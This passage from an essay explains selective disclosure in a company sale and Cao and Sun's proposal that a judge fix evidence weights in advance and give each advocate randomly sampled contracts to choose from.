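2. Silence would then mean a value of £1, £2 or £3 million, with an average of £2 million, so the seller with a £3 million company would also show the documents.
3. Silence would now mean £1 or £2 million, with an average of £1.5 million, so the seller with a £2 million company would show them too.

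Only the seller with the worst company has nothing to gain from disclosure, so the buyer should assume that a silent seller's company is worth £1 million.

This conclusion depends on the buyer knowing that the seller has the documents. Suppose only half of all sellers have them, regardless of what their company is worth. A seller who can prove a value of £1 or £2 million can now stay silent and pass for one with no documents. The average value of a silent seller's company is then about £2.6 million, so silence is still evidence of a low value, but much weaker evidence. It would also be weaker if disclosure were expensive or the buyer couldn't check the documents.

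A search program has no motive to hide a bad contract, so it is mildly reassuring when the program returns none. How reassuring depends on the program's recall, as with the record of replaced RFCs. The buyer should be more suspicious when the seller shows no bad contracts, because the seller chose what to leave out.

Real readers may not be suspicious enough. Cao and Sun cite experiments in which people corrected too little for selective disclosure, and analyse the extreme case of a judge who doesn't correct at all for how two opposed advocates choose what to show. Suppose one in five contracts in an archive requires consent. If a buyer and a seller may each show the judge any ten contracts, the buyer will pick ten that require consent and the seller ten that don't. The judge will conclude that half the contracts in the archive require consent.

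Their solution is to fix in advance how much weight each piece of evidence gets, and to count that weight only if the advocate shows the evidence. In the contract example, each side could receive 100 contracts chosen at random and decide which of those to show. The buyer would show about 20 that require consent, and the seller about 80 that don't. The judge would then see the correct share, 20 percent, without having to suspect either side of hiding anything.

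The solution is only theoretical so far, and it assumes that the advocates want exactly opposite outcomes. It is also designed to estimate an overall level and does little to find a single decisive contract. If only one contract in an archive of 1,000 could stop the sale, it would have a 10 percent chance of being among the buyer's 100, and the seller would have no reason to show it.
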